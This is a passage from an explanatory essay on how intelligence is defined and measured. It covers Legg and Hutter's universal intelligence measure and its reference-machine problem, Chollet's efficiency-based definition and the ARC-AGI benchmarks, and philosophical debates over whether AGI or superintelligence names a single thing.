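Here Σ means the sum over all the environments.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Test designers mark 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well by Legg and Hutter's measure.

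An agent that acts at random gets a low score because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because it can only play chess. A basic learning program that keeps a table of the rewards from each action and usually repeats the best one scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

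### The case for leaving people out

The formula applies to anything that can receive signals and act on them. It requires no language, particular senses or human culture, so in principle a fly, a person and a chatbot could all be scored on one scale. Each score is also absolute, so it does not change when other agents improve.

Legg and Hutter accept that a definition this general is hard to use as a test, but they think defining intelligence and testing for it are separate jobs. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. This is a good argument against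 defining intelligence by any fixed set of tasks, and AI developers have since strengthened it by training systems on the tasks used to test them.

They also reject MIRI's preferred approach of dividing intelligence by the resources it uses. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Under their definition, even a huge table of stored answers would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

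### Simple for whom?

The main objection is that the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes the language the programs are written in, and so the length of the shortest one. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and agent X scores 0.2 in A and 1.0 in B. On machine 1, A has a complexity of 2 bits and B has 5, so their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031, and X's total score is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.031 × 1.0 ≈ 0.081. On machine 2 the complexities are swapped, so X's total score is 0.031 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 ≈ 0.256.

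| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.256 |
| Agent Y | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.028 |

Y is nearly three times as intelligent as X on machine 1 and about a ninth as intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change the weights, but the limit is far too loose to protect the ranking. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any program. This makes the choice of machine harmless for many purposes, since a 1,000-bit translator hardly matters to a program of a billion bits. But universal intelligence uses the complexity as an exponent, so a 3-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2³ = 8, as in the example, where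 one weight fell by that factor and the other rose by it. A translator of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, would allow a factor of roughly 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a change of reference machine could reorder agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be severe. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever. They then chose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it gets nearly all the weight. If it gets 99.9%, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for every agent a computer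 could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". Dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem. They proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival.

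Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived and that a natural one would give sensible results, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried letting universal computers imitate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones, to see which machines would turn up most often in the long run. The calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This requirement also does little to exclude rigged machines. One of Leike and Hutter's needs only ten extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. Yet an AIXI built on it will stick to a fixed policy as long as the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, because it gives great weight to the possibility that any deviation brings disaster.

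Legg and Hutter had also suggested letting agents practice on sample environments before the test. AIXI can then do well whichever reference machine is used, but the scores of ordinary agents still depend on the choice of machine. A more promising reply is to use a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge counts in proportion to how often an agent would meet it. The measure would then track something people care about, but it would no longer be independent of them, since a bat and an accountant meet different challenges. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such weighting is arbitrary.

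Bruce Edmonds and others have raised a related objection, concluding from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. The theorem shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts the same. For example, there are eight three-digit sequences of 0s and 1s. Someone who sees the first two digits and guesses the third will be right for exactly four of them, whatever rule they follow, because each opening pair is followed once by a 0 and once by a 1.

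That does not follow, because Legg and Hutter do not weight every problem equally. If 000 and 111 count double, a player who always repeats the last digit scores 6/10, and a player who always switches scores 4/10. But the theorem implies that no agent is better than another until someone decides which environments matter more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a critique, accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

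### Attempts to calculate it

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. To be sure of an environment's complexity, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked around this by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic commands and used each program as an environment. Because they generated the programs bit by bit, each extra bit halved a program's chance of being produced, which gave the environments roughly the right weights. They discarded programs that ran too long, and ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

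After 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from the random one up to MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of AIXI that a real computer can run. MC-AIXI did less well in shorter trials because it learns slowly. Small changes to the language, such as adding symbols, made no real difference. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of machine, but Legg and Veness tried only one language, and all the agents were simple programs whose order was fairly easy to predict.

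In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an earlier, related test, people continue sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j. Each question's difficulty rating comes from a computable measure of complexity. The test includes only questions where one answer follows a much simpler rule than the others, so the choice of machine matters less. Legg and Hutter report that people's results were reasonable but object that the test leaves out exploring and acting.

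Human scores could count against measures of this kind. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do much better than some learning programs, since so much of the human brain processes information from human senses. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues later compared people with a simple learning program in small artificial environments, and the people did no better. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments were too random to suit people. They may be right, but most programs picked at random are also strange to people. A measure on which a person ties with a short program would do badly on Carnap's test of similarity, even if it were exact.

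### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet took a different lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so their scores would show a general fitness factor, but even a very fit person can't survive on Venus. Human thinking is also broad but not universal. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet therefore defines intelligence relative to a scope, a chosen set of tasks with a value assigned to each, and thinks the human scope is the only one we can sensibly assess. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a choice about which tasks count most, but theirs is hidden in the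 reference machine, while Chollet states his openly.

Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can buy as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying endless practice. A chess program's strength is thus mostly evidence of its developers' intelligence. What matters on this view is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gets out of what it started with and what it has been through. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

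value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in the scope.

Priors are the share of the solution the system has from the start. Experience is the relevant information it gains while learning, not counting repeats and noise. Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution must differ from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is to label negative numbers "false" and positive numbers "true". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule gets it wrong, but copying the label of the nearest known point gets it right.

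Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other needs 0.9, the first scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, before multiplying by skill and value. A system that starts with the complete solution scores 0 because it doesn't have to generalize.

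Like Dearborn's definition, Chollet's counts only the capacity to learn, so it excludes Legg and Hutter's giant table of answers. But Chollet measures all three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. The choice of reference machine matters less because Chollet uses complexity in ratios and not as an exponent. It can still matter when solutions are short.

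*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet could largely accept this, since he says he is offering a definition that researchers can act on, not the "one true" definition. His aim is close to what Carnap meant by explication.

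### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the definition along with a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or making a line bounce off an obstacle. The test-taker has three tries to draw the exact result of applying it to a new grid.

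The design follows the formula. The puzzles control priors by assuming only what people seem to have from birth, such as ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and simple shapes. They control experience by giving only a few examples of each rule. Each of the 1,000 puzzles is different, and Chollet kept 200 private. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. Chollet knew of no machine learning method that could make progress on them.

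He acknowledged that the test's construct validity was unknown, because nobody had shown that the scores predicted anything else, and that nobody had measured the puzzles' generalization difficulty. He also guessed that a program with human-level results could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this highly speculative.

In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. By Chollet's definition this shows very little intelligence, so a shortcut could solve about a fifth of the test. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with a model that kept training during the test. Around that time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, became the first general-purpose language models to do well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run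 the contests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026.

This is some evidence for the definition. Chollet wanted the test to detect adaptation rather than stored knowledge. For five years, larger models with more stored knowledge made little progress on it, and scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used rules that take several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for version 1, and the foundation confirmed that every puzzle was solvable by testing over 400 untrained people. The best contest entry in 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

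The foundation believes that leading models had in effect practiced for both versions. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's color code. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, though not how much the material helped.

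If the foundation is right, the tests broke one of Chollet's own rules from 2019, that unlimited practice data should not be enough to get a good score. The definition holds up fairly well, since it explains why a high score after a million practice puzzles shows less intelligence than the same score after three. But it also looks harder to use, because nobody knows how much relevant experience a large language model has had, and the formula's denominator can't be calculated without that.

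Chollet's plan to estimate generalization difficulty from how well people did on each puzzle also has a problem. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a large study of version 1 in which the puzzles that were hard for people were not the ones that were hard for AI systems, so human results are a poor guide to how difficult a puzzle is for a machine.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the efficiency of actions

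ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of colored cells, with no instructions or stated goal, and can press a few keys or sometimes click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The change came after AI systems had beaten the first two versions, but the idea was older. Chollet had written in 2019 that an interactive test, scored by how much feedback the test-taker needed, would more directly measure intelligence as he defined it.

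The score compares the number of actions a system takes in a game with the number people take the first time they play it. In March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. That gap partly reflects how the foundation chooses its tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If the tasks were chosen in the opposite way, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, people would score very poorly.

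The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. The model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second kind of software, according to Faisal. The best entry in the separate contest, where winning programs must be able to run offline, scored 72.56%.

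The leading systems now learn these games in about as few moves as people do. Whether they are as intelligent as people by Chollet's definition depends on what the test should count. The foundation calls it an "opinionated decision" to count only actions. The score doesn't include how long a system thinks between moves, or the years' worth of text and games it was trained on. Chollet's formula would count that training under priors, and in 2019 he advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also plots scores against the cost of the run, because it considers efficiency part of intelligence. Astra did better by that measure too with the second kind of software, at about $19,000 for the whole test instead of $26,000.

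The two Astra scores also raise the question of what is being measured. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its records as they grew long, it solved all six levels. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by running it inside NVIDIA's own agent software.

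The low scores may have measured forgetfulness more than an inability to learn, just as a person would play badly if they lost their train of thought at every move. Or the extra software may have done some of the work, in which case the score belongs to the model and the software together. Both the universal intelligence formula and Chollet's formula rely on the assumption that we know where the agent stops and the environment begins. That boundary is easy to identify for a person or an octopus, but for an AI system it is partly up to whoever sets up the test.

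Other recent proposals score AI systems on a list of human abilities. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This makes the ARC-AGI tests better at refuting a claim of AGI than at confirming one. A system that can't learn a simple game clearly falls short of the definition, but one that learns every game in the set shows only that it can learn games of that kind. The foundation expects to keep making new versions of the tests as long as it can find something that people learn more easily than machines.

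## The view that intelligence names no single thing

The mental testers, Legg and Hutter, and Chollet disagree about what intelligence is, but they all think the word refers to something that researchers could in principle measure. Several philosophers and scientists doubt this, for three reasons that people often confuse. Some argue that "intelligent" is a word of praise, some that ability has too many dimensions to fit on one scale, and some that people will always have good reasons to disagree about what the word covers.

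### Intelligence as a word of praise

The philosopher Tim Crane compares "intelligent" with "moral" and "rational" in an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call a thought or an action intelligent is to judge that someone did it well.
2. Qualities that we attribute by making such judgments have no hidden nature for scientists to discover.
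3. So intelligence has no hidden nature, and there is no single scale on which to rank people, animals and machines.

Crane points out that people who think unintelligently are still thinking. Thinking is a psychological process, and "intelligently" describes how well it goes, which depends on context. Someone who is poor at mathematics may understand other people well. We call this emotional intelligence without expecting psychologists to discover its essence. Crane accepts that there are facts about what human minds can do, but thinks that once we know them, there is nothing more to learn about intelligence. On this view, people who call performance on IQ tests "intelligence" are only choosing to use the word narrowly.

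The second premise is the weak one, because "healthy" is evaluative too. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) gives health as an example of what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and judges. It puts intelligence in the same class, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds AGI. Yet doctors still make discoveries about health. The judgment that strokes are bad gave them a reason to study strokes, but it did not determine their finding that high blood pressure makes strokes more likely.

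Health does support Crane in one way, since it has no single scale either. Whether someone with asthma is healthier than someone with a bad knee depends on what they want to do. This is because bodies can go wrong in many unrelated ways, not because "healthy" is evaluative. "Good sprinter" is evaluative too, yet we can rank sprinters by their times. Crane's conclusion about ranking therefore needs the further premise that there are several ways of thinking well and no fixed way to trade one off against another.

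Scientists can also replace an evaluative concept with a more exact one, as Carnap recommended. The psychologists Warne and Burningham propose that researchers study g instead of intelligence, arguing that statistics alone would fix its boundaries. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that g covers only the top of Carroll's three layers of ability, and that values come back in when researchers decide which tasks matter. For example, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and someone designing a test for dementia would reasonably choose different tasks. This is a good objection to the idea that g is free of values, but not to studying g, because whether a score predicts school grades does not depend on whether anyone approves of schools.

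Shevlin, Vold and colleagues offer another replacement in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019). They warn that the everyday notion of intelligence may not pick out any single capability, but they define general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of mental resources on many different tasks. Whether an animal or a machine has such a core is a question about how it works, and we could answer it without praising the animal or machine. Crane could object that this changes the subject, as Strawson objected to explication in general, but the new subject would still be worth studying.

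### Many abilities and no complete ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, supply the premise that Crane needs. Their own argument does not depend on intelligence being a word of praise:

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.
2. A system can be good at some of these and bad at others.
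3. Nobody can list the kinds and decide how much each one counts without making arbitrary choices.
4. So any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary.

The definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, and the third premise is a broader version of the problem of choosing a reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think general intelligence is a real capacity that people, apes and machines have in different degrees and mixtures. They deny only that all the mixtures can be ranked in a single order. A researcher could build a model that gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different figure.

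It doesn't follow that no system is more intelligent than another. Suppose that three systems take tests of algebra, reading faces and finding their way:

| | Algebra | Reading faces | Finding the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If all three tests count equally, Q beats P by 18 to 17. If algebra counts double, P beats Q by 26 to 22. But P and Q both beat R on every test, so R comes last whatever the weights. This last comparison uses only the order of the scores within each column. It doesn't assume that abilities are true quantities, an assumption the psychologist Joel Michell has criticized. Many dimensions therefore rule out a complete ranking but allow a partial one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

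How often one person or system beats another at everything depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. With ten unrelated abilities, one of two people picked at random will be better at all ten in about one pair in 500 (2 × (1/2)¹⁰). If the abilities correlate at 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the figure rises to 2/11, or about 18%. In most pairs, neither person is better at all ten, but a sensible average is much less arbitrary than with unrelated abilities, because moderate changes to the weights won't reorder people very much.

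Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on Howard Gardner's view that intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. The positive manifold counts against this, at least for the skills that mental tests cover. Their argument is stronger when the comparison includes animals and machines. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and there is no obvious reason for other species or computers to share our mix of strengths. Researchers can use factor analysis to check whether abilities correlate among AI systems.

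Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to perform at superhuman levels on some tasks and poorly on others that people find easy. They call this uneven profile "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of typical human beings. Their main example is image recognition. Engineers can make a program that normally labels pictures well mislabel one by altering it too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see, which counts against critics' claim that these errors prove the programs understand nothing. People are also fooled by optical illusions, and nobody regards that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

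In their view, one absurd mistake does not show that an AI system is unintelligent, and one high IQ score does not show that it has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people. This is sensible advice about testing, but a mistake can still matter a great deal to someone who wants to use the system for the task it got wrong.

### A dispute that evidence might not end

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie offered another way to explain the disagreement. He imagined a championship in a game rather like skittles, with no points, no judges and no final match. One team relies on speed, another on direction or spin, and each has supporters who call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. Supporters can give reasons and win converts, but no general rule settles who is right. Gallie thought people argue about art, democracy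 and social justice in much the same way.

For Gallie, such a concept expresses approval of a complex achievement. People can reasonably disagree about which parts of the achievement matter most, and nobody can predict what form it will take in new circumstances. The people who use the concept also know that others dispute their use of it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this to AI:

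1. If a concept has these features, evidence alone cannot be expected to end disputes about it.
2. Intelligence and AGI have them.
3. So we should not expect more evidence about what AI systems can do to settle, by itself, whether they are generally intelligent.

This argument uses both features that Crane and Chilson and Schwitzgebel emphasize. Gallie noted that when facts merely have many dimensions, insisting on one way of describing them would be absurd. People have a reason to insist when they are also praising something. This may be why arguments about who is really intelligent go on for years, while few people argue about whether height or width makes a box "really" large.

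Gallie added two conditions to distinguish an essentially contested concept from a merely confused one. People who use the concept in rival ways must all acknowledge and claim to follow the same original example, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or improve what that example achieved. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the shared example as the key to Gallie's theory. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether intelligence has such an example.

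Human intelligence is the obvious candidate for a shared example, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not take people as the standard, and other researchers deny that human intelligence is general at all. Without a shared example, some of the rivals may mean different things by "intelligence". Most of the dispute between Henmon and Dearborn, for example, disappears if we use separate words for knowledge and the capacity to learn. Other disputes are harder to resolve this way, such as whether understanding people should count for as much as understanding mathematics when a school chooses its pupils.

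Aguilera Briones also applied rival definitions of AGI to the claim that AI systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, a profile of human mental abilities or efficient learning did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI could replace workers. Whether a system counts as AGI can therefore depend heavily on the definition, although one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring.

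The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of it now out of date. For efficient learning, Aguilera Briones cited the best 2025 contest score on ARC-AGI-2, which the 2026 winner far surpassed. New evidence can therefore change whether a system meets a particular definition, even if it can't determine which definition is right. If some system eventually met all the main definitions, people could agree that it was generally intelligent without agreeing on what general intelligence is, just as everyone can agree that P is ahead of R.

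### A bag of useful traits

In *What is intelligent life?* (Aeon, 2024), the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam offer an evolutionary explanation for why people have one word for intelligence if it is really many things. They describe intelligence as a label for a set of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive. Recognizing these traits in others helped people choose whom to copy, befriend or follow. The traits appeared at different times. Our last common ancestors with chimpanzees already used tools about 7 million years ago, sharp stone tools followed about 3.4 million years ago, and some form of speech probably began between 2 million and 500,000 years ago.

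On this account, we call something intelligent when it solves a problem in a way that surprises us, and we often stop calling it intelligent once we understand how it did so. *Portia* spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even after losing sight of the target. Learning this changed what people expected of spiders, though the spiders' abilities had not changed. Desmond and Haslam think the same process explains why chess no longer seems a mark of true intelligence now that computers play it so well.

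Surprise explains only some of our judgments of intelligence, since people go on calling a colleague intelligent after years of good work that no longer surprises anyone. The traits could depend on one another even though they appeared at different times. The parts of the human hand also evolved at different times, and they work together very well.

Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence both to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed was in everything that burns, and to a rainbow, which exists only from a certain point of view. These comparisons have different implications, because chemists gave up phlogiston but physicists explained the rainbow and can say at what angle it appears. If intelligence is like a rainbow, researchers still need to explain why so many traits look like one thing.

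In humans, part of the explanation is that traits such as tool use, counting and impulse control usually develop together in children, so seeing one is good evidence of the others. Desmond and Haslam warn against making the same inference about a sea otter that uses tools. Their warning applies equally to a chatbot that writes good prose.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

A public argument in December 2025 concerned a narrower question, whether even human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. His example was chess, where computers easily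 beat humans because humans can't search through enough moves or remember enough positions. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in which he called "AGI" a misnomer for the same reason.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he argued that the human brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory, and so could in principle learn anything computable. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

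LeCun and three colleagues answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant. In their view, real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because of their limits, and they think their intelligence is general because they can't see the problems they can't handle.

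Neither argument is much use for telling general systems from narrow ones. By Hassabis's argument, almost any computer is general, because with unlimited time and memory even a simple program could learn a great deal by trying every possible program until one fitted the data. LeCun's argument would rule out every brain and computer. A rule that turns 100 yes-or-no inputs into a single answer has to cover about 10³⁰ combinations, and most such rules can't be described much more briefly than by listing every answer. No brain or computer could store a list that long, so the inability to learn these rules is not a weakness specific to people.

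The more useful question is how wide a range of things a system can learn under realistic limits, compared with other systems. LeCun and Hassabis have similar views on this. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can learn a wide range of "incredible things", which was Hassabis's point about chess and airplanes. The dispute is mostly over whether to call this "general".

The choice of word does affect what researchers aim for. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and could also do useful things they can't. They propose to measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Their definition doesn't treat people as the upper limit, but deciding which tasks are important still requires the value judgments that Crane and Gallie describe.

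### Whether AI already has it

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued the opposite case, that by reasonable standards it does. They used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They granted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thought it was enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They argued that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that language models had already shown more evidence of this kind than we ask of most people.

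In a reply published in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from someone's behavior, he argued, we also rely on knowing that the person has a human brain. Similarly, a quick look is usually enough to recognize fruit in a shop, but not if we know that people have been making imitation fruit. Maudlin is right that this background knowledge matters, but the table is not a decisive counterexample, because Legg and Hutter were willing to call one intelligent. They agree with Maudlin about what the table can do, but disagree about whether intelligence depends on how it produces its answers.

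Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the *Nature* article. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics point out that humans also move about and handle objects, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring this is a human-centered bias. They also deny that slow learning counts against a system, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one. The two are equally skilled at chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner showed more intelligence.

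Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Part of this objection is empirical, and GPT-6 Astra's later results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have weakened that part. But ARC-AGI-3 is also a benchmark, so these results don't fully answer the objection.

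Hassabis also said AI had not reached this point, telling an audience at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Yet he has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, which is nearly the definition in the *Nature* article. Well-informed people using nearly the same vague definition thus reached opposite conclusions within weeks of each other. They could disagree about the facts, which tasks are cognitive, or how many exceptions "almost all" and "pretty much any" allow.

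A vague term can still be useful. "Adult" is vague, but everyone agrees that it includes grandparents and excludes toddlers. When a law needs an exact line, legislators choose a somewhat arbitrary but workable age, such as 18. "General intelligence" was good enough for separating people from pocket calculators. It works less well for recent AI systems, which fall between the clear cases, and worst of all in a contract that gives someone new rights once AGI arrives. Such a contract would work better if it named the tasks and the standard of performance.

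### What becomes of superintelligence

Crane concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence, because there is no scale for it to be at the top of. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term well known, defined it as an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every domain of interest, which does not require a single scale. Crane accepts that there are facts about cognitive capacities, so he could accept that a machine might one day be better than anyone at physics, programming and persuasion. If he is right, such a machine would be just as possible and just as powerful, but we should not think of it as having more of a single substance, or assume that being better at physics would make it better at persuasion.

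Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a different reason for doubt. Their argument allows for superintelligence, since a machine that beat the best human at everything would outrank people however the abilities were weighted. But they think such a machine is unlikely, because machines designed so differently from us will probably keep some weaknesses that we lack. They think machines will more likely far surpass us in many areas and fall short in others. There may then be no moment when AI reaches human level overall. They cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard.

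If Gallie's account fits, people might go on disputing whether a machine was superintelligent long after it had outperformed them at most things, because they could disagree about which domains count as "domains of interest". Desmond and Haslam's view suggests that we could also underestimate a machine that succeeded by methods so unlike ours that we failed to see them as intelligent.

Whether a machine has surpassed human intelligence also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or with humanity as a whole. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social and collective, so a machine that outdoes an individual has not necessarily outdone humanity. A machine could be a better physicist than any living person and still discover less than all the world's physicists working together. Bostrom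 also distinguished between surpassing individuals and surpassing humanity.

The best-known argument about superintelligence requires even less than Bostrom's definition. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be put on a scale. But the explosion could start with just one ability, designing AI systems, which researchers could track by how long each system takes to produce a better successor. Whether the successors would also improve at other things depends on how closely abilities are linked in machines.

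## The view that building AI will show what intelligence is

Until recently, humans were the only highly intelligent things anyone could study. This has made it hard to tell which features of human thinking belong to intelligence in general and which are peculiar to us. Some writers on AI think this is why the arguments about how to define intelligence have gone on so long, and they expect researchers to settle them by building other minds and comparing them with ours.

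Kevin Kelly makes this case in The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*. The microscope led to the germ theory of disease, and Kelly expects AI to lead to a theory of intelligence by letting scientists take thinking apart. At present, he argues, we don't know whether intelligence is one thing or several, how to measure it, or how much energy it needs. (The human brain runs on about 25 watts, so the answer may be "not much".)

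Kelly also compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers improved for decades by trial and error before anyone understood heat. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that an engine's power comes from the difference in temperature between its hot and cold parts. In modern terms, the largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

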